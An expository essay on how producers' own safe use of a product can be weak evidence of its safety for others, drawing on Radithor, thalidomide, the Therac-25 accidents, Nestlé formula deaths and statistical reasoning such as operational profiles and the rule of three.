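| Person | Role | Radium-226 (µCi) | Radium-228 (µCi) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eben Byers | Radithor customer | 349 | 600 | Died at 51 of radium poisoning |
| William Bailey | Maker of Radithor | 159 | 140 | Died at 64 of bladder cancer |
| Everett Field | Physician | 92 | None reported | Died at 81 of a cerebral haemorrhage |
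| Findley John | Physician | 711 | None reported | Alive at 82 |

Bailey's two figures are nearly equal, as they would be if most of his radium came from Radithor. They correspond to about 750 bottles at the guaranteed strength, which suggests that he drank a great deal of it and perhaps believed in it. But the same calculation gives Byers, his most devoted customer, more than three times as many bottles, even though Bailey drank Radithor for years.

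Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers* claims that radium probably killed Bailey as well. Rowland does not draw that conclusion. The Argonne researchers firmly linked internal radium only to bone sarcomas and cancers of the sinuses and mastoid. Bailey had bladder cancer, which is fairly common in men who never drank Radithor.

John's case is harder to explain by amount alone, because he absorbed twice as much radium-226 as Byers. Luck may be part of the explanation, and so may the radium-228 in Radithor. With Argonne's bone-sarcoma weight of 2.5 for radium-228, Byers's total rises to about 1,850 µCi, compared with 509 for Bailey and 711 for John. Byers did not die of bone sarcoma, so that weight may not suit his illness. However, soon after intake, radium-228 also gives soft tissues nearly six times the alpha-particle dose that radium-226 does.

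### From bottles to risk

At the guaranteed strength, each bottle of Radithor would put 0.2 µCi of each isotope into an adult's blood, or 0.7 µCi in total after weighting the radium-228. A customer who finished one case and then stopped would absorb 21 µCi. Reaching 100 µCi, the lowest total at which Argonne had recorded a bone sarcoma, would take 143 bottles. That would take almost three years at a bottle a week, or about seven weeks at the three a day Byers drank.

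On Rowland's final curve, added risk rises with intake to the power of 3.15, so a customer who drank 300 bottles had about 1,400 times the added risk of one who drank 30, ignoring the correction for very high intakes. His alternative model has a threshold at 79 µCi, so in that model a customer who stopped before about 113 bottles had no added risk. Most customers may have stopped well before that, if only because of the price. Three bottles a day cost about $1,100 a year, which Byers could easily afford.

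This curve predicts cancer, so it can't directly explain Byers's death. But visible bone damage also depended heavily on how much radium a person had taken in. A team at Argonne scored X-rays of 360 women who had worked with radium dials. Moderate or advanced changes were quite common in women who had taken in more than 100 µCi of the main isotope in their exposure, and no woman below that level had them. Byers's intake was well above that level for both isotopes. Bailey's was above it by less, and Field's was slightly below it.

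Both findings come from women who worked with dials. Men may be less susceptible, so the curve may overstate the danger to the four men in the table. The estimates for Radithor also assume that customers absorbed radium from water about as well as from other sources.

### John's patients and other treated groups

In 1951 John told an Argonne researcher that he gave patients 10 µCi every five days, for a total of 100 to 300 µCi. He said he had taken about 1,000 µCi himself and given his wife about 200. Researchers later estimated that 508 µCi had entered her blood, so she received more than twice the amount he remembered, even if every dose was injected into a vein. His figures for his patients may be no more reliable.

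John never named his patients, but researchers located 29 people he had treated. They measured the radium in 21 of them, most of whom had high intakes. Five of the 29 developed bone sarcomas, and another developed cancer of the mastoid.

Researchers noticed some of those 29 people because of their symptoms, so the sample was not random. If John treated 300 people and researchers found every bone sarcoma among them, the rate would fall to 1.7 percent, still many times the natural rate.

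Outcomes varied within one family that received radium from John. The father, a dentist and physician, had a systemic intake of 1,180 µCi and died of aplastic anaemia at 79. His son had an intake of 720 µCi and died of a heart problem at 55. The mother had the smallest intake, 193 µCi, but only she died of bone cancer, at 74.

Another physician who had been John's patient gave his wife and two young sons a glass of radium water every day for about two years. When researchers questioned the older son as an adult, he did not at first remember taking it. In 1981, doctors diagnosed the younger son with mastoid cancer, 52 years after he started drinking the water. The radium measured in his body implied an intake of only 26 µCi, but Rowland considers this estimate too low because a growing child's bones may have lost much of the radium.

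Records from two institutions avoid some of the problems with John's patients because they list people who received radium whether or not they later fell ill. At Elgin State Hospital in Illinois, doctors injected 41 psychiatric patients with an average of 189 µCi. These patients developed three bone sarcomas and five cancers of the sinuses or mastoid. At a clinic elsewhere in the Midwest, 116 patients received an average of 43 µCi, nearly all by injection, and had none of these cancers.

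We would expect this difference from the steep risk curve, but the two groups are not directly comparable. The clinic's patients were older and already physically ill, and lived for an average of 16 years after treatment, compared with 31 years at Elgin. Some of them would have died before a cancer could appear. Patients at both institutions may also have taken unrecorded radium.

Researchers have no such lists for Radithor. The Argonne files include just over 80 people who drank it. If every customer had finished one case, 400,000 bottles would have supplied more than 13,000 people, so the files probably contain very few of the ordinary users. Researchers therefore cannot determine from the files what proportion of Bailey's customers he harmed.

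### Personal survival as proof of safety

After Byers died at 51, Moyar defended Radithor by telling reporters that he had taken as much of the radium water as Byers had, or more. Time quoted him in April 1932 as saying, "I am 51 years old, active and healthy".

Moyar may have been telling the truth about his health. His claim about the amount is less convincing, since few people drank three bottles a day for two years, and John's recollections show how badly a doctor could misjudge the radium taken in his own household. But even an accurate claim would have proved little, because most people who took in enough radium to cause bone cancer never developed it, and those who did could stay well for decades first. John had taken enough to put him in danger and was still alive at 82, when some of his patients had already developed cancer.

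Moyar also said he had never lost a patient to radium treatment. He could say this only because he blamed Byers's death on a combination of blood diseases that had brought on gout. The autopsy and the state of Byers's jaws pointed to radium, and Time reported that Byers's friend Mary Hill had died of the same cause the previous autumn. According to ORAU, Moyar said he never had more than a dozen patients on radium water at once, so he had few cases of his own to learn from.

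New York's mayor, James Walker, also drank radioactive water, which he made three times a day with a device called a Radiumator, and he told Time that he would not stop. The device added radon to the water, not radium. Half of any amount of radon decays in less than four days, while radium can remain in bone for the rest of a person's life. Walker could therefore have drunk his water for years and stayed well, but that would not have shown that Radithor was safe.

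## Thalidomide and the Therac-25

Sellers of radium tonics differed from their customers mainly in how much they swallowed. With the sedative thalidomide, the amount mattered less than who took it and when, because a tablet that helped an adult sleep could stop an embryo's arms from forming.

### A sedative that seemed safe

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954, and its researchers published the first account of the drug's effects in 1956. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, they claimed that, unlike phenobarbitone and some other sedatives, it made mice less active without first exciting them. Grünenthal sold the drug in West Germany as Contergan and advertised it as non-addictive and completely safe.

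By 1959 an estimated one million Germans were taking thalidomide every day, according to Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, a biography of one of the doctors who exposed the drug's effects. The British distributor, Distillers, told customers that even pregnant women could take it safely. Doctors had found that it relieved nausea, and the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that they received free packets to give patients with morning sickness. Companies eventually sold the drug in 46 countries.

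By the end of 1959, many adults who took thalidomide had complained of stomach trouble and polyneuritis, a disease that affects several nerves at once. Anyone at Grünenthal who took the drug regularly could have developed the same symptoms. But nerve damage in adults did not indicate that the drug could also deform embryos.

### Seventeen days in early pregnancy

Thalidomide interferes with organs while they are forming, so it cannot deform an adult's arms or ears. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* places the dangerous period between day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, and reports that a single 50-milligram tablet taken during that time was enough to cause birth defects.

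The injuries depended on when in pregnancy the mother took the drug. Children whose mothers took it between days 20 and 24 could lack external ears. After day 24 it damaged the inner ears, eyes and arms, and after day 27 it damaged the legs. Some children had deformed thumbs even when their mothers took it after day 31. Arm and hand defects were the most common, affecting up to 87 percent of people with thalidomide injuries, according to *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy*.

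This window covers about 6 percent of a pregnancy, so most of the days on which a pregnant woman might take a sleeping pill fall outside it. It begins when her period is about six days late, and she may not yet know that she is pregnant. Morning sickness often starts at about the same stage, so selling the drug for nausea made women more likely to take it on the days when it did the most harm.

Nobody knows exactly how many children thalidomide injured, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* estimates more than 10,000 worldwide. Between 30 and 40 percent of affected infants died, many of them early, partly because of malformed digestive organs. The drug also caused an unknown number of miscarriages.

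### What the animal tests left out

Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide non-toxic. Accounts disagree about whether anyone gave it to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Whonamedit claims that researchers did, but at the wrong time and in doses so large that the fetuses died. *The History of Thalidomide* states that nobody gave it to a pregnant animal before people took it. The second account is more believable because the first also says the researchers found no side effects in the pregnant animals, which is hard to reconcile with the fetuses dying.

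Some later papers report that scientists saw no birth defects in rats or mice before thalidomide went on sale, which is true but gives little reassurance if nobody had looked for them. Within five months of the drug's withdrawal, researchers showed that it damaged rat and rabbit embryos. Over the next ten years they found malformations in seven other species of small mammal and eight species of monkey. Monkeys given the drug between days 23 and 31 of pregnancy had offspring with the same deformities as the affected children.

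The idea behind such a test was not new either. One of the papers in *English Translations of 3 early German papers* credits Gregg with showing in 1941 that rubella in early pregnancy could cause malformations. Later researchers matched the date of a mother's infection to the organs damaged in her child. A company could therefore have known in the 1950s that an embryo might be vulnerable for a short time to something its mother tolerated well. Grünenthal tested for sedation and poisoning in animals that were not pregnant, so none of its tests covered the weeks when an embryo's organs form.

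The Conversation's *What is thalidomide and how did it cause so much harm* reports that no doctor running a clinical trial of the drug, in Germany or elsewhere, appears to have connected it with birth defects.

### The child of a Grünenthal employee

The first child known to have thalidomide injuries was born with damaged ears on 25 December 1956. The father worked for Grünenthal. Niesel and Herzog (2013) report that his wife had taken the drug before its release and that the baby had no ears.

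The Conversation says Grünenthal first marketed the drug as a flu remedy in November 1956, while Whonamedit dates its launch to October 1957. The child's injury came before both dates. If the pregnancy lasted the usual 266 days, fertilisation took place in early April 1956, and the days when the drug can stop the ears from forming fell in late April.

A family connected with the company suffered thalidomide's worst effect before any customer could buy the drug, yet the company went on to sell it for about four years. One injured child probably wasn't enough to identify the cause, because some babies are born with damaged ears for other reasons and the birth came about eight months after the mother took the drug. To see a pattern, someone had to know of several such births and ask each mother what she had taken. The company would have been more likely to do this if it had kept records of pregnancies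 among the people who tried its drug.

### How McBride and Lenz found the link

Once sales grew, the injuries became easier to recognise because many were so unusual. Some children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. In September 1961 the German scientist Wiedemann published the first paper to warn of an increase in such defects, according to *Teratology*.

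In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had seen three children with malformed limbs and bowels at Crown Street Women's Hospital. He searched the patients' records and found thalidomide was the only likely cause they had in common. *Thalidomide scandal*, an encyclopedia article, credits a midwife at the hospital, Pat Sparrow, with suspecting the drug first. McBride began to suspect it around mid-1961, but his letter to *The Lancet* did not appear until 16 December. Accounts conflict about how Distillers' representatives in Australia responded in the meantime. The company's Liverpool office received the news on 21 November.

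The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion independently. He and Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of an affected child, had spent months visiting families without finding an obvious cause. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that on 11 November 1961 the mother of a girl born without arms told Lenz she had taken Contergan. He asked other families about it and telephoned Grünenthal five days after that interview. The company withdrew the drug after ten more days of argument, a decision Lenz attributed largely to press reports. Shops in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan went on selling thalidomide for several months.

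Lenz later gave evidence at a trial over the drug. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* describes his graph, on which malformations followed thalidomide sales by eight months. That is roughly the expected delay, since a child injured between days 20 and 36 after conception is born 230 to 246 days later. Lenz had also considered X-rays, television radiation, nuclear fallout and attempted abortions as causes, and rejected them all.

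Grünenthal's lawyers objected that statistics cannot prove a cause when nobody knows how the drug works in the body. But doctors did not need to know the chemistry to conclude that thalidomide was responsible. Two rising curves can coincide by chance, but here the delay between them matched the embryo's development, individual mothers had taken the drug at the relevant time, and experiments on monkeys produced the same injuries. Grünenthal continued to deny that the drug was responsible for years, and Lenz reported a growing suspicion that the company was protecting itself from legal claims.

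### A radiation machine without its old safeguards

The worst Therac-25 accidents happened because hospital staff operated the machine in ways its makers had not tried. Its beam would have burned an engineer as badly as a patient, so susceptibility does not explain the accidents.

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either an electron beam, for shallow tumours, or an X-ray beam, for deeper ones. To make X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a metal target and passed the X-rays through a cone-shaped filter that absorbed most of them. This took about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment needed. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the machine produced the high-current beam while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose.

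Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had developed an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with a French firm. The Therac-20 had interlocks, mechanical and electrical devices that prevent the beam from starting when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these and relied on software to do the same checks. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the computer scientists Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct what followed.

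One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from earlier machines. AECL did a small amount of software testing on a simulator and most of it on the whole machine. At a meeting with hospital users, AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

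In 1983 AECL also estimated the chance that each component would fail, as part of a safety analysis. It assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. Radiation doses at the time were usually measured in rads, and 100 rads equal one gray. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The table gives the dose estimates that Leveson and Turner collected.

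| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer, with severe radiation damage to the hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scars and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
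| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

These doses are uncertain. When hospitals recreated the faults, their machines delivered widely varying amounts. The figure for the second Tyler patient comes from AECL's own test of the fault.

Operators of the Therac-25 had learned from daily use to expect harmless faults. The machine stopped often, and one clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a minor fault, the machine paused and the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, up to five times in a row. In Hamilton, the screen showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator pressed P four times, and each attempt may have added to the overdose.

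### Eight seconds at Tyler

The hospital at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator was preparing an electron treatment for a man's back. She typed X for X-ray when she meant E for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings. AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering the treatment plan took too long.

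The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was too high or too low. The screen showed 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had ordered, and she pressed P to continue. The reading was probably low because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors.

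The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up for help when the second pulse hit his arm. The operator was in another room and could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. A doctor examined him and suspected nothing worse than an electric shock, and the hospital treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day.

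Leveson and Turner trace the fault to the way several parts of the program shared information. When the operator entered X and reached the bottom of the screen, the program began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes to the entry during this time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If she changed X to E after that first delay and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, this part of the program did not detect the correction.

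Another part of the software read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. But the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software apparently did not check for the mismatch. A slower typist would have finished the correction after the magnets were set and would not have triggered this sequence.

### Why AECL could not reproduce the fault

Two AECL engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day after the first accident and never saw Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction before treating a man with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning for help.

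Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they reproduced the error message and found that it depended on how fast she edited the entry. Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the fault, and he succeeded only after Hager told him to type quickly.

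This is unusually direct evidence that AECL's tests had missed a condition of ordinary hospital work. The engineers had the machine, the code and a report of the accident, but they lacked the speed the operator had acquired by entering hundreds of prescriptions.

Beginners could also trigger the error. The Therac-20 contained the same faulty code, and at the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using one. He found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the error. Like practiced operators, they used the machine differently from its designers. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was hurt.

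The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. Before each treatment, the software repeatedly checked the machine's setup and added one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the turntable check. *Therac++*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the beam could then start in the wrong position if the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment.

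A tester who pressed the button at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the fault on each attempt, and about a two-thirds chance of missing it in a hundred attempts. Years of work with a seemingly reliable machine would therefore have given AECL's staff little protection against this error, unless they pressed the button this way very often.

### Warnings that AECL received

Unfamiliar operating habits can explain why AECL missed the Tyler fault before the accidents began, but not why it was so slow to act once patients were injured. In June 1985 the physicist in Marietta asked the company whether the beam could have struck his patient without spreading out, and its engineers said this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.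 Yakima's physicist later wrote that this claim was one reason his hospital did not suspect the machine when its first patient developed burns.

Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine end a treatment completely after any dose-rate malfunction. The company instead cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. In February 1986 it told Yakima that no similar injuries had occurred, and according to Hager it told him much the same in March. Hospitals therefore could not compare their patients' injuries. Better reporting between users and producers might have exposed the danger sooner, even before anyone understood the code.

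Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the deaths on one software error, since complex programs will always contain others. The missing interlocks offer a stronger lesson, because the Therac-20, which had them, contained the same bug but did not cause the same injuries. After the accidents in Tyler, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cursor key and tape over its contacts, but did not describe the danger. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration objected and demanded a fuller plan. AECL eventually added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in newer systems.

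### Infant formula and unsafe water

Much of the danger of infant formula came from the water families mixed with it. A German chemist patented the first formula in 1865. When sales declined in rich countries in the 1960s, companies increasingly promoted it in poorer ones, where many families used water from rivers or unprotected wells. Bacteria in that water can give a baby severe, sometimes fatal diarrhoea. Formula may also replace breast milk, which helps protect babies from infection.

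Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, tried to measure the effect. Nestlé was the largest formula producer and often the first international one to enter a market. The paper's January 2025 revision covers more than 2.6 million births in 38 countries. The economists compared siblings born before and after Nestlé's arrival in 18 of the countries with siblings born over the same periods in the other 20. They analysed families with clean water separately from those with unclean water.

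Among families with unclean water, deaths in the first year rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births, or 27 percent, after Nestlé entered. Among families with clean water, the estimated increase was 3.6, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests contaminated water caused most of the additional deaths. The study did not measure whether formula harmed the survivors in other ways.

The economists apply the result to every country where Nestlé sold formula in 1981 and estimate about 212,000 infant deaths that year (95 percent confidence interval 114,000 to 310,000). They estimate 10.9 million deaths from 1960 to 2015 (5.8 to 15.9 million). The longer total is much less certain than its interval implies, because it assumes that deaths rose steadily from zero in 1960 to the 1981 figure and that an effect measured in the first five years after Nestlé's arrival continued for decades. Other companies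 often entered at about the same time, so Nestlé may not have caused all the deaths the study attributes to it.

The estimate has also changed a lot. The first version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, used a somewhat different set of countries and found an increase of 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births among mothers without clean water. Applied to the same births in 1981, that figure would give about 103,000 deaths, which is below the bottom of the revised interval. The paper is still a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. The finding that formula was more dangerous with unclean water is therefore better supported than any particular death toll.

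A factory can test formula for nutrients and bacteria, but it cannot test the water in a customer's home. A Nestlé scientist who fed formula to her own baby in Switzerland would probably have used clean water and read the instructions easily. In the study, the increase in deaths was concentrated among babies of less educated mothers, some of whom may have found the labels hard to follow.

Public health campaigners were warning of infant deaths by the mid-1970s, so Nestlé could not claim ignorance for long. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1978, Senator Edward Kennedy asked a Nestlé executive what responsibility the company had when mothers mixed formula with unclean water, and the executive said it had none. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow an international marketing code. The economists still found about 12 additional deaths per 1,000 births among families with unclean water in countries Nestlé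 entered after 1984.

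## Why producers' own experience can miss a harm

A Nestlé scientist could have fed formula to her own baby for a year without learning what it did to babies whose families took their water from a river. The general argument behind this example runs as follows:

1. Producers' exposure pattern differs from that of production workers, consumers or bystanders.
2. The harm depends on that difference.
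3. Producers judge a product's safety partly from their own use of it.
4. Producers' good record with the product is therefore weak evidence that it is safe for other people, and producers will tend to trust that record too much.

The first two premises are enough to make the record weak evidence. The third is needed only to explain producers' overconfidence, since their experience would be just as uninformative if they ignored it, but it would not mislead them. The argument does not imply that a product is dangerous, because it may be safe for people whose lives its producers know nothing about.

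### Adding up the risk

Suppose the engineers at a ladder company stand their ladders on level ground 99 percent of the time and on a slope the other 1 percent. A climber falls once in a million uses on level ground and once in 10,000 on a slope. Multiplying the share of uses in each condition by the risk in that condition and adding the results gives the engineers a total risk of 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000, or about 2 falls per million uses. Customers who put the same ladder on a slope 10 percent of the time have about 11 falls per million uses.

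In general, the risk per use is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

where p₁ is the share of uses that take place in the first condition, r₁ is the risk in that condition, and so on for all k conditions. If customers have different shares, q₁ to qₖ, their risk exceeds the producers' risk by

(q₁ − p₁)r₁ + (q₂ − p₂)r₂ + … + (qₖ − pₖ)rₖ

This sum is zero if both groups meet each condition equally often. It is also zero if every condition is equally risky, because each group's shares add up to 1. Customers therefore face a greater risk than producers only if some conditions are more dangerous than others and customers spend more of their time in them. If producers spend more of their time in the dangerous conditions, the sum is negative and producers face the greater risk.

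The conditions and their shares make up an operational profile, an idea that John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and two colleagues introduced in 1987. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, explains that the profile was originally meant to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measured in testing would reflect real use. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* illustrates the profile with a telephone system called Fone Follower.

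In slides about the same system, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to answered voice calls that involve no pager, 0.17 to unanswered ones and 0.15 to fax calls. A tester with time for 1,000 tests would run about 180, 170 and 150 tests on them, respectively. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends dividing development work among a product's functions in the same way, by how much people use them.

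Staff who use their own product at work are also testing it, but the way they use it reflects their own jobs. Briand (2010) points out in lecture slides on software reliability that engineers can make claims about reliability in the field only if they test under similar conditions.

Matching the public's profile is not always enough, because the profile reflects how often each condition occurs and not how severe the resulting harm is. Women between days 20 and 36 of pregnancy would have been a very small share of the people who took thalidomide, so a tester who chose a few hundred users in proportion to their numbers might have included none of them. Testers have to weigh the severity of a harm as well as its probability, and a rare condition with a terrible outcome needs more testing than its frequency alone would justify.

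### What a record without failures can show

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time they have performed it. If each operation has the same chance p of going wrong, the chance that n operations in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is lower still for any larger p. After 300 operations without a complication, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the risk is no more than about 1 in 100.

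This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it at a time when many who performed keyhole surgery were claiming to have no deaths or even no complications. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

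O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, specifies that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Producers' use of their own product often meets neither requirement. An engineer who opens the same file every morning for a year has run something closer to one trial than 250. The probability of failure can also vary from one condition to another. If a thousand men took thalidomide and none developed nerve damage, the rule would put the risk of nerve damage in similar men at no more than about 0.3 percent, but it would give no upper limit for the risk to an embryo.

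In a hypothetical case, a program loses a user's file once in every 10,000 sessions in which the computer's disk is nearly full. The company's staff have new computers and rarely fill the disks, so they are unlikely to see the fault.

| | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share with a nearly full disk | 0.01% | 2% |
| Sessions with a nearly full disk | 20 | 2,000,000 |
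| Expected number of lost files | 0.002 | 200 |

The staff have a 99.8 percent chance of never seeing the fault if it exists, and a 100 percent chance if it doesn't. Someone who initially put the probability of a fault at 50 percent should therefore lower it to 49.95 percent after learning that the staff have never seen one.

The public loses 100,000 times as many files as the staff, because it runs 500 times as many sessions and each is 200 times as likely to involve a nearly full disk. The staff would probably have missed the fault even if their disks had been nearly full as often as the public's, in 2 percent of sessions. They would then have expected 0.4 lost files, with a two-thirds chance of losing none. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, they would need about 30,000 sessions with a nearly full disk. That would take 1.5 million sessions if they used the program as the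 public does, and 300 million if they used it as they normally do.

The rule of three can give false reassurance here. With no failures in 200,000 sessions, it puts the upper limit at 15 failures per million, or 1,500 in the public's 100 million sessions. The expected number is 200, so the limit happens to hold. But suppose the program lost a file in 1 percent of sessions with a nearly full disk. The staff would still have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures in their 20 such sessions, while the public would lose about 20,000 files, far more than the limit of 1,500. An exact calculation based on those 20 sessions alone gives an upper limit of 14 percent, which is too high to rule out the 1 percent failure rate.

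Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the risk may also backfire when people use the number in further calculations. If a company lists 100 possible kinds of failure and sees none of them in 10,000 sessions, the limit for each kind is 0.03 percent, and the limits add up to 3 percent. Yet the same sessions contained no failures of any kind, so the limit for the total should also be 0.03 percent. Winkler and his colleagues recommend starting from all the available information about the risk, not only the count of zero. For the program, this might include reports that similar software had lost files on full disks.

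### Faults that appear only in the field

In ordinary engineering, where nobody dies, producers also miss faults that they have every reason to find. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to inspect the tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other used a robot arm and a camera to place components on the dots.

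In the one and a half to two years between the machines' first use and the study, factory workers met 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose causes engineers had identified. Twenty-two of them had surprised both the developers and the users. For example, the component-placing machine sometimes failed to locate the metal patterns on a board. The developers had tested it on sample boards from the factory, which were all green, and assumed that every board was. Some were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the metal against them. The factory's staff knew that boards varied in colour but did not realise that this would matter to the developers.

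In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem existed while the developers were designing the machine, and in 10 of those they had it. For example, they knew that factories used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory because solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the mounds of paste when the robot arm pressed them down.

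In the other seven cases, someone created the relevant condition after the machine was in place. For example, engineers working on a different problem made the plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner, so the inspection laser passed through it and measured the wrong layer. The original developers could not easily have anticipated this, however carefully they thought.

Von Hippel and Tyre explain why it is so hard for experts to avoid such surprises by listing every difference between the laboratory and the factory. A circuit board has a size, weight, flexibility, chemical composition and many other properties besides its colour. Colour became important only when the engineers chose a camera and lighting that didn't work with yellow boards. The harm does depend on a difference in exposure, as the second premise requires, but producers often can't tell in advance which difference that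 will be.

These developers were not hiding anything. They worked for the same company as the people who used the machines, and it lost money whenever a machine stopped. The study is therefore good evidence that producers can miss a fault without bad faith, although it covers only two machines at one company. The factory workers' problems were also easier to notice than the dial painters'. A stopped machine is obvious, and most of the mismatches that existed from the start were discovered within a month of installation, whereas a painter's bone cancer could take decades to appear.

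Designers can make the same mistake about people that these engineers made about boards. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called designers' habit of treating themselves as typical users "I-methodology". Nelly Oudshoorn and her colleagues later found it among the designers of Amsterdam's Digital City, an online community of the 1990s. The designers, most of them men who were comfortable with computers, wanted to include everybody but built something that suited people like themselves. This is evidence about convenience and taste, and designers who trust their own preferences about a menu may still be more careful about safety.

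### Inventors who were hurt first

Producers sometimes meet a hazard earlier and more intensely than anyone else. Soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, experimenters tested their equipment by holding their own hands in the beam. Clarence Dally, a glassblower who worked on X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, did this repeatedly. He developed cancer and died in 1904 despite several amputations, and Edison abandoned his X-ray research. Elite Learning's *The Radium Dial Tragedy Over X-posed* mentions Dally's death among the warnings that did not discourage people from taking jobs in the radium paint industry.

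Kovarik and Neuzil report that by November 1924 the New York World had counted 140 scientists who had died from working with X-rays or radium. These deaths were an exception to the pattern of inventors escaping harm. But the newspaper thought they had led to a solution, and told readers that tested precautions had made X-rays and radium as harmless to operators and patients as typing. According to Sharpe, in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*, seven dial painters died between 1922 and 1924. Their death certificates gave causes that included syphilis, gum disease and phosphorus poisoning.

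The precautions had been developed in response to injuries among people who worked near radium, so they protected that group. In January 1922 the U.S. Public Health Service began an 18-month study of the staff who measured radium at the Bureau of Standards. According to Coursey, its physicians tested the workers' blood and taped dental X-ray film to their bodies to see where the rays were strongest. The film showed that their foreheads were receiving rather large doses. The physicians also noticed that the staff were breathing radon that leaked from some radium containers, and recommended electric fans. They examined 12 people but followed only five for the whole period.

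This was probably the most careful health study of radium workers at the time, and it improved conditions at the Bureau. Yet the physicians did not realise that radium could settle in bone, and they had little chance to discover it from people who handled sealed tubes. In 1929 another author reported that blood tests every two months had found no sign of injury among the Bureau's employees for several years, but this did not show that dial painters were safe.

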